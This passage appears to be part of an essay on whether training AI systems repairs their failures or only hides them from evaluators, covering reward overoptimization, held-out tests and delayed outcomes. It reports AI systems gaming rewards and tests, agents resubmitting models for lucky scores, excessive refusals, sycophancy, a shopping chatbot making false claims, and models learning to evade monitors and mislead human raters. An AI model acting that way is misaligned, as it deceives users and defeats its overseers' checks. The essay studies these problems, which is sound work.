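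The guarantee requires that the robot not waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their attempts to correct it. These conditions are demanding, but the most important assumption for the dispute about visibility is that the person in the model sees the full state of the world at every check, including the well-being that the designers found hard to measure. The proof therefore shows that people can repair failures they can see, which Wentworth already accepts.

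Sven Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the same model. Changing the proxy in the recommended way requires measuring every attribute and knowing how much each one matters. If people could do that, they would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies helps, but they may all leave out the same thing.

Neth also argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for disaster is too weak in one way. Suppose total utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, where neither can fall below zero and 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If both attributes started at 3, utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to about 4.25. The condition holds in both cases, but maximizing happiness lowers utility only in the first, because in the second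 beauty can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness.

In another way the condition is too strong, since it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state in which it falls to its minimum is worse than the present one. When this is true, fully optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition seems plausible for many things people value, but it gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

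One remedy Neth considers requires much less information. People could optimize a proxy, stop as soon as life seems to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether things were improving. Neth finds this plausible but warns that the harm may come late and that people may not be able to tell whether the optimization caused it. Those warnings are fair, but the remedy still shows that repair does not require a complete measure of what people want, since a rough sense of decline may be enough if it comes in time.

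A proxy can also be almost right and still lead to a bad result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at a stepping stone to its goal, where the proxy gives one-twentieth of the reward for the goal. The agent earns the most proxy reward by staying on the stepping stone, because after reaching the goal it would have to spend a very long time elsewhere. This failure is severe, but anyone who checks whether the agent ever reaches the goal can easily see it.

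### Hidden from which observer?

Wentworth's argument is true by construction only for the observation channel that training optimizes, and only if training removes every failure visible in that channel. Any failures that remained would then be ones people do not observe there. In practice, training leaves some visible failures, which is why developers can still see current models cheating on coding tests.

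The software executive's scheme keeps the failure off the dashboard, but customers can still notice that their files have disappeared, and the executive could find out by reading their complaints. Keeping a failure off the dashboard is therefore not enough to hide it from every channel.

Different measures might share some of the same errors. Suppose that developers have two measures of a model's output, each the sum of true value and an error, both with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the variance of each error comes from mistakes common to both measures, and the other half is independent. If training on the first measure raises it by 20 points, the second rises by only 15, and true value rises by 10. The developers can tell from the 5-point disagreement that something is wrong, but it reveals only half of the 10-point gap between the first measure and true value. If all the errors were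 shared, both measures would rise by 20 and the developers would see no disagreement.

They might also train on every measure they have. In the same example, suppose they reward the model for the average of the two measures until that average rises by 20 points.

| Average change | Training on the first measure | Training on both measures |
|---|---|---|
| First measure | +20 | +20 |
| Second measure | +15 | +20 |
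| True value | +10 | +11.4 |

Training on both measures produces a slightly better model, so developers have a good reason to do it. But the measures then agree even though a hidden gap of 8.6 points remains. Adding a measure to training can therefore improve the system while removing the evidence that its scores are too high.

Finally, hiding a failure might be easier than fixing it. Suppose that fixing a fault takes six hours and hiding it from one channel takes two. If each channel requires a separate trick, hiding the fault is quicker with one or two channels. With four, hiding it takes eight hours, so fixing it is quicker. Training is similarly more likely to find whichever solution is easier to reach. Extra channels help less when one trick fools them all. In Christiano's example, a false sense of security would affect complaints, opinion surveys and elections together, because all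 of them depend on what residents believe. Insurance claims for stolen property would be much harder to affect in this way.

In the discussion of Christiano's scenario, Shulman quoted an earlier essay in which Christiano had argued that it is generally much easier to control what sensors record than to improve the world itself. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting sensors involve intermediate stages that show signs of tampering, which a weaker AI could recognize and penalize. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. It may fail sooner if the model learns from the penalties to tamper without showing those signs, since training can reward behavior that the weaker AI fails to catch, as it can with any other evaluator.

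## Whether a repair removes a failure or hides it

A penalty for tampering may teach a model to stop tampering or to tamper where nobody looks, and most training probably does some of both. Richard Ngo raised the possibility of such a mix in the discussion below Wentworth's essay. He objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails, and that anyone who assumes it fails will conclude that RLHF is useless. Ngo suggested a scale for how well trial and error works, with a threshold above which humanity survives. In this picture, RLHF moves us up the scale for a while and then stops helping. Ngo considered it an open question whether we reach the threshold before that happens, but tended to think we would if developers did not overuse RLHF.

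### What commerce already repairs

Wentworth replied that companies repair visible problems without help from safety researchers, mostly by collecting bad cases and training the model not to repeat them. He argued that this is enough in worlds where trial and error works, so safety research on RLHF adds nothing in those worlds.

Ngo thought this left out the worlds in between. RLHF might work only because researchers had improved it in advance, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Or it might fail early enough to show researchers what to build instead. Wentworth acknowledged that he was making a substantive claim that these worlds were rare enough to ignore. He thought it would take a strange coincidence for commercial repair to fall short and for the extra rounds of trial and error from research to make up the difference.

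Wentworth had also put the chance that trial and error fails for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) close to 100%. Ngo pointed out that this is different from dividing the possible worlds into easy and hopeless ones, since someone who does that expects a fair number of easy ones. Ngo also found it odd to base such confidence on Christiano's scenario, since Christiano considers the effect far less important than Wentworth does. Wentworth accepted the distinction and said he had used the argument that needed the fewest assumptions.

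Ngo and Wentworth still disagreed about where effort does the most good. Ngo argued that if trial and error narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails in even 5% of worlds, the best work might be aimed at those worlds. Wentworth distrusted plans to do slightly more of what everyone already does, because the remaining problems are usually ones that standard methods handle badly.

That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it supports some research on repair. Customers reward a company when a fault stops appearing, but they usually can't tell whether the company removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. Companies therefore make many repairs but face little commercial pressure to find out which kind they have made. Research that could tell the two apart would add something that businesses don't already supply.

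### One thousand failures

Suppose a system has 1,000 failures and its evaluators can see 900 of them. Training removes a share *f* of those 900 and hides the rest from the evaluators. The system then has 1,000 − 900*f* failures left.

If *f* is 0.9, training removes 810 failures and hides 90. With the 100 that nobody could see before training, 190 remain. If *f* is 0.5, 550 remain. In both cases the evaluators now see none. Much of the dispute between Ngo and Wentworth is about the size of *f*. Evaluators cannot determine it through the observation channel used in training, though they might with independent checks.

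Even when *f* is 0.5, the system has 450 fewer failures than before, so the claim that training made things worse needs a further step. A hidden failure may do more harm than a visible one, because nobody works around it or tries to fix it. If it does *h* times as much harm, training reduces the total harm only when

*f* > 1 − 1/*h*.

For the training to help, *f* must be above 0.5 if hidden failures are twice as harmful as visible ones, and above 0.9 if they are ten times as harmful. Two people who agree about *f* can therefore disagree about whether the training helped, because they disagree about how harmful hidden failures are.

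Repeating the training does not help if the same evaluators judge every round, because after the first round they have nothing left to report. With *f* at 0.5, the count stays at 550. If each round instead brought in new evaluators who could see 90% of the remaining failures, including those that earlier rounds had hidden, three rounds at the same *f* would leave about 166 failures, fewer than a single round with *f* at 0.9. Repeated rounds of RLHF probably fall between these cases, because new ratings correct the reward model's errors more than they correct the raters' errors.

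### Harms's 11 percent

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) roughly estimated the chance that repair keeps working until people have built a safe and powerful AI. Harms has proposed building AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. Wentworth had cited his own 2022 essay as a reason this could not work with current methods.

Harms starts with Yunna, an imperfectly corrigible AI system of roughly human ability from his novel *Red Heart*. Yunna runs as thousands of cooperating copies and reasons in text that people can read. Specialists study its inner workings, and other staff set traps for it. Its training rewards it for shutting down on request and for reporting any copy that urges it to scheme. Some of the training examples are wrong despite careful checking, so its idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong too. Harms asks whether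 very careful people could repair Yunna. He thinks they would probably fail, and Wentworth is sure they would.

Harms reduces Wentworth's reasons for failure to three: sudden jumps in ability, deception or hidden problems, and confusion about what people want or what they are measuring. He puts their chances of causing disaster at 25%, 50% and 70% respectively, figures at the high end of what he finds plausible. The chance of avoiding disaster from all three is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

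He presents the estimate as thinking out loud, and it depends heavily on treating the three dangers as independent. A team that is confused about what it is measuring will probably also be bad at noticing deception. If deception caused disaster only in cases where confusion also did, the chance of success would double to 22.5%. The estimate is more useful as a list of what has to go right than as a forecast.

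Harms hopes, in part, that a roughly corrigible system would search its own mind for faults and report them. Wentworth answered that training can only reward reports that look like the result of such a search. Faking the search may be easier than doing it, and both people and current models make up explanations of how they reached an answer.

Harms replied with an imagined argument about a student who earns cookies for passing algebra tests. The student might be cheating, or might have learned a few tricks that work only on easy equations. The teacher can look for cheating devices, set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence, though not proof, that the student understands algebra.

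Wentworth thought this way of reasoning mostly fails in practice. People use something easier to observe as evidence about something hard to observe, but they understand the situation so poorly that they may not know which way the evidence points. He had argued this more generally in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), which draws on his time as a data scientist at a startup. His team tested many changes to the company's sign-up pages and thought it was learning what users wanted to see. It later turned out that the pages sometimes took seconds to load, and some of the biggest improvements had come from changes that happened to hide the delay.

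Harms also asked whether other fields make progress despite similar problems. Wentworth replied that they mostly don't unless they have something like market feedback, which works only if enough customers can recognize a bad product.

This is a serious objection to trusting any single test of a repair. But in the same essay, Wentworth proposes measuring many different things, since enough varied measurements may reveal what an experiment is actually measuring. In the sign-up case, he found the delay by looking through the server logs. Whether AI developers can estimate *f* therefore depends on how much their measurements differ from the ones that guided the repair.

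### Repairs judged on tests they never saw

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) judged repairs partly on tests that had not been used to develop them. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten known failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has inserted into text the model is processing) and reward hacking, defined in the study as exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants.

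Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, and receive its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

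They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions.

Chen and colleagues also hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents. On all ten failures, the method that scored best during the search also beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark. For reward hacking, the search tested, among other things, whether a model would tamper with its own grading rubric, while the held-out benchmark was a set of text adventures in which earning points conflicted with behaving ethically. The improvement on the text adventures is some evidence that training away reward hacking can work beyond the cases used in training.

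Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method for each failure and tested it with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behavior and an AI judge scores the result. They had not used these audits in the search or in choosing the methods. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

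The held-out benchmarks were similar to the ones used in the search. Chen and colleagues required them to test the same mechanism in a new setting, so a repair for lying under pressure did not have to stop a model from lying when told to. For power seeking, the held-out test was a different set of games from the same benchmark. The results show that the repairs also worked on tests that had not guided the search, but not how different those tests could be before the repairs stopped working.

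For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Rank on the benchmarks used in the search | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method, near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

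The prompt injection repair achieved about 86% of the possible improvement on the audit, but the deception repair achieved only about 28%. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap on the benchmarks. The difference between 85% and 28% does not give a value for *f*, because the audit scores the worst behavior anywhere in a conversation and so may be harsher. It does show that a repair can score much better on the measure that guided it than on another measure. The prompt injection result suggests that *f* can be high for one failure and much lower for another.

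For both failures, nearly all the improvement on the audit came in the lower half of the ranking. In the upper half, benchmark scores kept rising, but results on the deception audit did not improve at all. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as an established pattern, since they audited only four methods per failure. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, or the small models may have been close to their limit.

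Anthropic also reports that human researchers closed only 20% of the deception gap. The 28 people in the study had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of who has better ideas. Repeated attempts also make a lucky score more likely. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

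### When a single test guides the repair

The clearest evidence of a low *f* comes from a variation in which the agents worked with only one benchmark. On prompt injection, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model became worse. The first benchmark's test questions were new to the model, so it had learned to resist that kind of attack, but not prompt injection in general. The value of *f* therefore depends partly on what counts as one failure. It is high if the failure is falling for that style of attack, and close to zero if the failure is obeying injected instructions at all.

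Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each of three teams of eight agents worked with a different benchmark. An agent's best method typically achieved 69%, 24% or 79% of the possible improvement, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on the benchmarks that team had never seen, the average change was close to zero.

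A repair can do much better on one test than on another, even when both tests guided it. In one of the sycophancy experiments, the agents could use any training data but could only train the model to imitate example answers, which is the simplest training method. Their best repair achieved 37% of the possible improvement on a test of the feedback that models give users, but only 1.1% on a test built from posts asking whether the poster was in the wrong. A developer who looked only at the first test would think the repair had removed more than a third of the sycophancy.

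A repair can also replace one failure with another. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal achieved 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 29% for those they accepted. They caught the excessive refusals because they had decided in advance to measure them. All ten reported repairs passed their checks but made the models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five cases. The check for this could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

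Success on the measure that guided a repair is much weaker evidence about *f*. In a further experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The repaired model reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but the score came from the same kind of Petri audit that had guided the search. Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made a model more likely to show that it knew it was being tested, which removes one way to fake an improvement. A model that recognized the tests without showing it would still have passed. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system for repairing safety failures automatically, which lowered the rates of sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak on evaluations aimed at those problems. Unless those evaluations differed enough from whatever guided the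 repairs, one would expect lower failure rates on them whether *f* was high or low.

All of these experiments concern failures that somebody already knew how to test for, like the 900 that evaluators can see in the thousand-failure example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work with when a failure has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about research that is harder to judge, where neither people nor AI agents may notice a systematic error. Developers who find no way to align the next system at least know that they have failed, but an unnoticed error in convincing results would lead them to believe they had succeeded, even if no AI had sabotaged the research.

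### Repairing the cause or the symptom

Developers can fix the cause of a failure, or they can train the finished model to stop the behavior. Adding the missing conditions to the Lego robot's reward fixes the cause, as does rewriting a coding test so that a program can't pass by returning memorized answers. Training a model on examples of programs that actually solve the task addresses only the symptom, because cheating will earn reward again if the developer goes back to training on the faulty test.

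Chen and colleagues' experiments address symptoms in this sense, because the agents started with finished models and did not change the process that had made them. One agent attributed sycophancy to earlier training that had rewarded agreement, but its remedy was further training on top of that. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even if *f* is high just after a repair, some failures may return once the model is trained on the old rewards again.

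Some repairs that target a symptom come closer to the cause than others. In one example, a model knew that Canberra was the capital of Australia but went along with a document that named Sydney. Teaching it to ignore the added text would have made it worse at following ordinary instructions, which are also added text. One agent instead trained a model on pairs of passages that were identical except that the planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The model could get both right only by responding to whether the statement was true. At the other extreme, researchers have found that penalizing a model for misconduct in its visible reasoning can make the misconduct harder to see without stopping it.

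The evidence for repairing causes comes mostly from individual cases like the Lego robot, where the cause was easy to find. Finding the cause can be much harder, even when the failure is obvious. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* retells a story from the physicist Richard Feynman about an experimenter who wanted rats to choose the third door from wherever they started. They kept returning to the door where they had last found food. He repainted the doors, changed the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. They were recognizing the sound of the floor, and he could stop them only by setting the corridor in sand. He could see where the rats went, so he knew that each earlier repair had failed.

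Developers using RLHF often have no such clear signal. The failure may occur because raters prefer agreement to correction, or because they don't have time to check a confident answer. Fixing either problem means giving raters better instructions, more time or more knowledge, which costs more than another round of training. A developer who judges the result by the same raters' approval has little reason to pay for this, since another round of training can score just as well.

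## Measurements kept out of training and results that arrive late

A held-out measurement, one not used in training or to choose between versions, can help developers tell whether a repair has removed a failure or only hidden it. Training inflates scores on the measure it optimizes, but a second measure with different errors can stay roughly accurate.

Later outcomes can serve the same purpose. A shopping assistant may convince a customer that a television has a sharper picture than it does, but it can't change what the customer sees at home. Evidence that arrives only after a system's output has had its effects is called delayed ground truth.

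### A judge that training did not use

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a proxy can drift from what it stands for. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores, which the optimization never used.

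They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain *R* in the gold score:

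- best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and on how much data it was trained on. In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

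With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers would achieve 83% of the largest possible gain, and picking the best of about 150 would achieve all of it. Picking the best of 60,000 would achieve only 66%, even though the proxy would rate those answers highest. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

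Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it only slows the rise in true value. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall is extremal failure, because the optimized answers are unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect models this weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The failure was therefore unintentional, and it showed up in a second measurement but not at all in the optimized score.

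Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of the repair loop. If developers divide the same amount of optimization into *k* rounds and train a new proxy on fresh gold labels for each round, the gold score gains an extra β*d* ln *k* and peaks *k* times as far out. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the fresh labels come from a judge who is always right.

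### Why developers have no gold judge

In the experiment, the gold judge stands in for human raters, and its scores count as correct by definition. A real equivalent would have to measure the target accurately, be cheap enough to use thousands of times, and be kept out of training. Human raters are expensive and make mistakes. Automated judges are cheap, but they are often trained on human ratings, so they can reproduce the same mistakes. A developer who had a perfect judge would sensibly train on it rather than keep it out of training.

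A reward model can differ from the raters' choices, and those choices can differ from what the raters want. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment covers only the first gap. They treat the robot hand that appeared to grasp an object as an example of the second, where a gold judge of this kind would have rewarded the trick. They also warn that real reward models may share many errors.

Similar curves have been found for newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score for these methods and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not cure the over-optimization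 and may have made it worse, so a developer who fixed that visible fault would still have had the larger problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

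√(min(ln *M*, *K*)).

Once *K* passes about ln *M*, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. In the experiments, the peak gold score did rise in line with √(ln *M*), although ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. This growth is very slow, with √(ln *M*) increasing by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A developer would need exponentially more data to keep optimizing harder without passing the peak.

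These studies all use a model as the gold judge. They are good evidence that a held-out measurement can expose a blind failure, but they can't show that developers have a measurement good enough to expose the failures that matter most.

### How a held-out measurement wears out

A measurement stops being held out once developers use it to choose between versions. If ten equally good versions of a model are tested with a noisy score, the highest score will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the true quality. With 100 versions, it will be about 2.5 above.

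On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets 80% right in the long run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If versions this accurate make independent errors, the best of ten will score about 82%, and the best of 100 about 83%. On a new test, either winner would score about 80%. Chen and colleagues' agents exploited this effect when they resubmitted unchanged models.

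Inflation of this size is easy to correct for, because it depends only on the number of versions and grows slowly. It becomes much worse when each choice depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an analyst who wants to predict a label from many attributes. She splits the data into a training half and a held-out half, keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both, and combines them into a classifier.

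Suppose each half has 10,000 records, and there are 10,000 attributes that have nothing to do with the label. If the analyst requires a correlation of at least one standard deviation in both halves, about 500 attributes will pass by chance. A classifier that takes a majority vote of these attributes will be right about 63% of the time on the held-out half but only 50% of the time on new records. By comparison, picking the best of 100 useless classifiers would inflate the score by little more than one percentage point. AI developers run a similar risk when they use the same test to choose training data, adjust settings and decide when to stop.

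The simplest protection is to collect new data for every question, but the data needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout instead. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out data:

1. The developer does anything with the training data, then asks about a figure such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates that figure on both the training data and the held-out data.
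3. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

This works because the developer can tailor a model to the held-out data only by learning about it, and most answers reveal very little. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal a disagreement grows more slowly than the square of that size. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) reports a simulation in which the method prevented the overfitting that ordinary reuse caused.

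However, the mathematical guarantee holds only for very large held-out sets. If a developer wants answers to 1,000 questions, accurate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and allows for ten disagreements, the theorem taken literally requires about 70 million held-out records. Such proofs give conservative estimates and the method may work with far fewer, but a safety test that people write by hand will have only a tiny fraction of that number.

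Another protection is to tell the developer only whether a model passed. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the developer could have seen at most 2^*k* different sequences of results. From this, Dwork and colleagues conclude that the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*k* times what it would be on a fresh test. If the chance on a fresh test is one in a million, the limit after ten answers is about one in a thousand. After 20 answers the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

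Like the Bonferroni correction, these methods protect only against results that look good by chance. They also require the developer to keep the data secret even from its own staff, who may be under pressure to release the model.

### Outcomes that take decades, and outcomes that someone can simulate

Later outcomes are less likely to become unreliable as checks through repeated use, but they may come too late. Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of leaded gasoline. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal its harm. A test that could reveal it would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and public use in effect became that test. The evidence eventually led countries to stop using leaded gasoline in cars, but only after the damage had been done.

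Developers can sometimes simulate a late outcome before collecting feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots to help customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see all the features, and the customer might need a particular one, such as 8K resolution. A language model playing the customer judged the conversation either as soon as it ended (immediate feedback) or after a simulation showed whether the chosen product met the requirement (hindsight feedback).

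Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each customer had really done. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so the best possible score was 1.

A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average real score was −0.71. It had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the real score to 0.18.

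Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, which they had trained with the two kinds of feedback.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

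The ratings people gave at the end of the conversation did not show that one chatbot was much worse. The difference was obvious once they learned whether they had bought the right thing. This supports both sides of the dispute, because training on approval had hidden a serious failure from the people who gave the approval, but a single later question was enough to expose it.

The simulation helps because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulated product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues found that the method still worked, though slightly less well, when the chatbot's own underlying model, rather than a much larger one, simulated the outcomes.

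But even if persuasion doesn't affect a simulation's results, the simulation can still leave out harms its designers didn't know about. If they didn't know what leaded exhaust does to people, the simulation would show only that drivers' engines ran more smoothly. The simulation is also a proxy, and its results are no longer held out once they guide training. If it wrongly treats one brand of television as suitable for everyone, a chatbot can learn to recommend that brand without misleading anyone about it.

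Hindsight also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a comparison between two systems can miss when the evaluator sees only the first *N* steps of what follows. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the comparison misses at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference. When consequences count 10% less with each month, a year of hindsight misses at most 25% of that largest difference. When they count only 1% less, the limit rises to 88%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for slow harms that people care about as much as immediate ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated chains of events will need better simulations than theirs.

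### What a delay costs

When no simulation is good enough, developers have to wait for real outcomes, and AI systems change in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of task that models can reliably complete had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the four-month rate, if evidence takes 24 months to arrive, current systems can complete tasks about 64 times as long as the systems it describes could.

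| Delay before the evidence arrives | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The heart drug trial followed patients for an average of ten months. The drugs did not change during the trial, so the results applied directly to what doctors were prescribing. But a ten-month study of an AI system may describe a product that its developer has already replaced.

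Recent history suggests that the 24-month figure is not exaggerated. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. The trend may not continue, and it is already hard to measure. METR, which runs the measurements, could establish only that the later Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks were nearly too short to test the model.

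Old evidence can still be useful after systems improve. If a two-year study finds that people trust confident answers too readily, that will probably remain true of the next model's users. But a finding that a model rarely makes serious mistakes may not hold for a successor that works alone for days, since the successor does different work and has more opportunity to do damage. Twenty-four months is only an example, as some failures of deployed products come out within days and others take years. Still, if the evidence takes 24 months to collect, checking whether a repair worked takes another two years, which leaves time for very few rounds of trial and error.

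### What both kinds of check miss

Held-out measurements and later outcomes can both miss a harm that nobody measures. In the shopping experiment, the score was 1 if the customer bought the cheapest suitable television and 0 if they decided against buying one. A chatbot that talked people into buying televisions they didn't need could score very well, both immediately and in hindsight. Waiting longer would help only if somebody recorded what the purchase did to the customer's finances and connected it with the chatbot. Wentworth makes a similar point about lead in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. People notice deaths, but they may not notice for a long time if something slowly makes a population less intelligent or more aggressive.

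Measurements kept out of training can also miss errors that they share with the proxy. A held-out judge may do so if it learned from the same human ratings. Later outcomes can share the proxy's errors too, if the system's original advice determines what people find out. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating, so someone whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating. The researchers could count the missed opportunity only because they had the full list of products and features.

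## Whether evaluators can still see failures as models improve

Extra measurements and later outcomes help only if an evaluator can recognize a bad result. In RLHF the evaluator is a rater, and after release it may be a customer, a specialist or another AI model. As models improve, these evaluators could miss more failures, either because the work becomes too long or difficult to check, or because training makes faulty work look better. A larger share of each score would then come from the hidden error E rather than the true value V.

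### A direct test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a short Python program. The researchers knew which outputs were right because several people had answered the questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

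The question-answering model had two versions. One learned from a specialized reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. The other learned from a general reward model built on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing a problem's two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

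Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, specialized reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
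| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
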